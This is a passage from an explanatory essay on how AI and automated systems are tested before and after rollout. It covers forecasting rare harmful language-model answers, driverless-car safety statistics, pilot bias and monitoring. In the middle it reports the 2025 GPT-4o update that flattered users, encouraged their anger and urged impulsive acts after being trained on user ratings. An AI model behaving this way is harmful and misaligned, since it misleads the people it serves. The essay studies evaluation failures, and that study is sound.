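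In one release, the test took about 65 seconds to detect longer waits. In another, a bug stopped films from playing on several kinds of device, and the test raised an alarm after 11 seconds. Lindon and colleagues say the previous method would have taken 30 minutes or more.

Showing that a release is harmless takes much longer. Suppose a developer wants 95% confidence that the share of waits below any given length differs by no more than 5 percentage points between versions. By the Netflix formulas, the developer needs about 14,000 observations per group if it checks the results once, and about 52,000 if it can check them any number of times.

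Netflix knows within seconds whether a film has started, but a welfare office may need weeks to find out whether an applicant deserved an investigation, and testing more often would not shorten that wait.

### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

If a single failure could do serious harm, waiting for one to appear is a poor plan. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues try to predict such failures from a small set of test questions on which the model has behaved well. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

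A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a question that gets a safe answer today may have, say, a 1% chance of a harmful one. The method uses these chances:

1. For each test question, estimate the probability p of a harmful answer, for instance by asking it many times.
2. Convert p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten questions with the highest scores and plot each score against the logarithm of how rare such a score is.
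4. Fit a straight line and extend it to rarer questions.

Suppose the riskiest question in 100 has a 0.1% chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1% chance. As powers of ten, these are 10^−3 and 10^−2, so the exponent shrank by a third. If the trend follows a straight line, the exponent keeps shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase in questions. The riskiest question in 10,000 would have a 4.6% chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 100,000 a 13% chance.

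The researchers tested this on questions another language model had written about making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the forecast for the riskiest question was within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a test that only counted failures might have found none.

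Jones and colleagues assume that the test questions come from the same source as those in real use. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that if real use includes a rare kind of question that is missing from the test set, the line describes only the other kinds, and the forecast can be far too low. They also tried the method on real chatbot users' messages that the dataset marked as toxic, and measured the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the highest chance was too low for all eleven models they tested.

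They address this by training the model until the forecast becomes accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. They allow only changes that lower the risk scores, so that the model doesn't become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In two artificial tasks, a game about keeping a password secret and a maze with rare traps, the forecast's squared error fell by factors of 14 to 60.

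A milder version of the training also improved the forecasts for toxic messages. But the training inputs have to include the rare kind of question, or something similar enough for the improvement to carry over. A developer who has never thought of that kind of question still has the same problem.

### Users who liked the wrong model

A trial with enough users can still miss a problem if it measures the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

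OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model's automated test results had looked good and that, in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly wrong, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. The company chose to rely on the users' approval rather than its testers' impressions.

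OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was behaving badly, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A larger trial would probably have made the mistake look more convincing. Many people enjoy flattery, so testing more users would have measured more precisely how much they liked it. The training had a similar weakness, because the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this reward and several other changes, which had each looked helpful alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

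In its first statement about the episode, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Someone who enjoys being told that a bad business idea is brilliant may rate the answer highly right away, then invest their savings and regret it.

OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block a release over behavioural concerns even when users' ratings are good. It also plans to let volunteers try some models early. They may notice problems that don't show up in ratings, but people who volunteer to test a chatbot probably differ from those who turn to it for comfort.

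Limited use can also reveal problems that tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that monitored use by the company's own staff exposed unwanted behaviour in a model built for long tasks. OpenAI paused access, then restored it on a limited basis after adding safeguards.

### Driverless cars

Road deaths are so rare that the rule of three gives enormous distances. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove their reliability. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the report's starting point, a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. If the cars drove that far without a death, we could be 95% confident that their death rate was below the human rate.

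A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover about 274 million miles. When the report came out, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles, according to Fortune (2016).

Driverless cars could easily fail this test even if they were much safer than human drivers. If they killed people at half the human rate, they would be expected to cause 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles, and would have only a 22% chance of causing none. After one death, they would need to drive about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

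Waymo, a driverless-car company, has expanded city by city. It opened driverless rides to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2020, and later added San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Expanding gradually limits the harm from an early fault, but each new city has different roads, weather and drivers, so a good record in Phoenix is weaker evidence of how the cars will perform in Atlanta.

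Waymo's safety claims rest mainly on types of crash that are more common than fatal ones. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by the end of September 2025, with about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than it estimates for human drivers on comparable roads. That distance is less than half of RAND's 275 million miles, so it can't establish much about the death rate.

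*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains why outsiders have trouble checking such claims. American regulators collect reports of driverless-car crashes, but the reports don't include the miles driven, so a company with more cars will tend to report more crashes even if its cars are safer. California also collected counts of how often test cars handed control back to a person. Those counts depend on where a company chose to test, and a cautious company may have had its drivers take over sooner.

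Dividing crashes by miles is better, but someone has to decide which human drivers to compare with. A car that avoids snow and motorways should be compared with people driving in the same conditions. Waymo has the most complete records but also benefits from a favourable result, so Lin and colleagues want the methods to be open and independent researchers to repeat the analysis where possible.

#### Passing a stopped school bus

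In the United States, drivers generally have to stop when a school bus is letting children on or off. Federal regulators opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus. The Austin school district then reported at least 19 similar cases since the start of the school year, including some after Waymo said it had updated the software. In December Waymo issued a recall, which meant correcting the cars' software.

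Crash statistics would not have revealed this fault, because a car can pass a bus illegally many times without hitting anyone. Cars also rarely meet a stopped school bus. If a car meets one every 5,000 miles and passes it illegally one time in 100, the fault appears once in 500,000 miles on average, and the developer needs 1.5 million miles for a 95% chance of seeing it. A tester who sets up the scene needs about 300 attempts for the same chance. Deliberate tests are far more efficient at finding dangers that somebody has anticipated, so a rollout is most useful for finding the rest.

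### Why pilots mislead

Pilots are good at finding common failures. For example, *The pilot we killed* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nebraska Medicine abandoned an AI tool for its cancer registry when its accuracy in the pilot levelled off near 80%. At that error rate, even 20 cases have a 99% chance of containing at least one mistake. Pilots are less reliable for predicting how well a system will work elsewhere.

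Pilots can mispredict the results of a full rollout, partly because organisations rarely choose pilot sites at random. The economist Hunt Allcott studied this problem in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (2015), using 111 randomised trials with 8.6 million American households. The trials tested letters from the company Opower that compared a household's energy use with its neighbours'. The first ten trials substantially overstated the savings in the next 101, even after he adjusted for detailed information about the households.

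Each trial was sound for its own site, but power companies in more environmentally minded areas had adopted the programme early, and their customers responded more strongly. Companies had also started with households that used a lot of energy and so had more to save. Uber faces the same risk when it tests a feature in a few cities before releasing it in all its cities. Choosing the test cities at random from the release list would remove this bias, though a small sample could still be unusual by chance.

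Pilots also tend to get extra help. At Penda's clinics in Nairobi, a respected colleague coached the clinicians at each site to use the AI tool. Finding 15 good coaches is much easier than finding 1,500, and later ones may be less skilled or have less time. In *The Voltage Effect* (2022), the economist John List uses the term "voltage drop" for the loss of benefit as a programme grows. He argues that researchers should build the constraints of full-scale use into the first trial. For an AI tool, this could mean testing it with ordinary staff and training, and with the support budget that every site will eventually have.

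Relying on volunteers can also hide failures, because they may be more patient, more skilled with computers or more hopeful that the system will work than other users. A short pilot also misses seasonal conditions and problems that take time to develop. Self-driving cars tested in July encounter few school buses, and clinicians who check every answer in the first month may trust the program too much by the twelfth.

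Some effects appear only when nearly everyone uses the system. In the Thai eye-screening study, nine sites referred 31.5% of patients for further care. If clinics screened all of the country's 4.5 million people with diabetes once and referred them at the same rate, its 200 retina specialists would get an average of about 7,000 referrals each. The nine sites could send their patients to specialists who still had room, so a study of those sites could not measure the delays that nationwide screening would cause.

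A randomised comparison can also miss effects that appear only when everyone has the system. If a chatbot helps half of the applicants for a job write better letters, those applicants may get more interviews than the other half. When all the applicants have it, the employer still has the same number of interviews to offer. The trial correctly measures the advantage over people without the chatbot, but giving it to everyone removes that advantage.

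### Watching the system after everyone has it

When a rollout ends, everyone is on the new version, so the developer has no comparison group to help find the cause of a later fall in performance. To keep one, the developer can leave a small random group on the old version for some months, if withholding the new version does its members no serious harm.

With many systems, engineers also find out only later whether an output was correct. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, point out that a lender may wait months to learn whether a borrower defaults, and that some frauds are discovered only when a customer complains. Engineers therefore watch for changes in the inputs, but these changes are only weakly related to how much worse the model has become.

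The same change in the inputs can also have different causes. Leest and colleagues give the example of a music service that predicts which customers will cancel. If the records show people listening less, customers may be losing interest, in which case more of them will cancel. But a database fault may instead have replaced some listening figures with zeros, with customers as interested as before. Retraining the model may help in the first case, but in the second an engineer needs to repair the database.

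The researchers created both kinds of change and estimated the model's score without using the new answers, to show what happens when engineers assume the wrong cause. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of cancellations the model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. The table gives the average error of each estimate.

| What had changed | Assuming no change in performance | Assuming customers had changed | Assuming the records had changed |
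|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half the records showed zeros | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

The middle column of estimates uses importance weighting, the standard remedy for covariate shift. It worked almost perfectly when customers had changed, but when the database had failed, it did worse than assuming that performance had stayed the same. Leest and colleagues propose logging each database fault, copying it into old records with known answers, and reweighting those records to match the current customers. In their experiments, accounting for both customer changes and database faults generally improved the estimates. However, the faults were simulated, and engineers can copy only the faults they have detected.

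Pilots and staged rollouts do not replace a regular check in which people work out the right answers for a few hundred randomly chosen cases, including those the system did not flag. The developer also needs to keep a working copy of the old version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and decide in advance who can restore it.

### Legal conditions for tests on real people

Article 60 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) lets developers test certain high-risk systems, such as programs that assess job applicants or welfare claims, in real conditions before they go on the market. The developer needs a test plan and a national authority's approval, and has to be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A test can last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more. Participants normally have to give informed consent and can withdraw at any time, so the test normally covers only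 willing people. In the United States, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025) sets minimum safeguards for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people. An agency can run a pilot without meeting all of these safeguards if the pilot is limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies and tracks it. The agency must still apply the safeguards where practicable and, where possible, tell people about the pilot and let them choose whether to take part.
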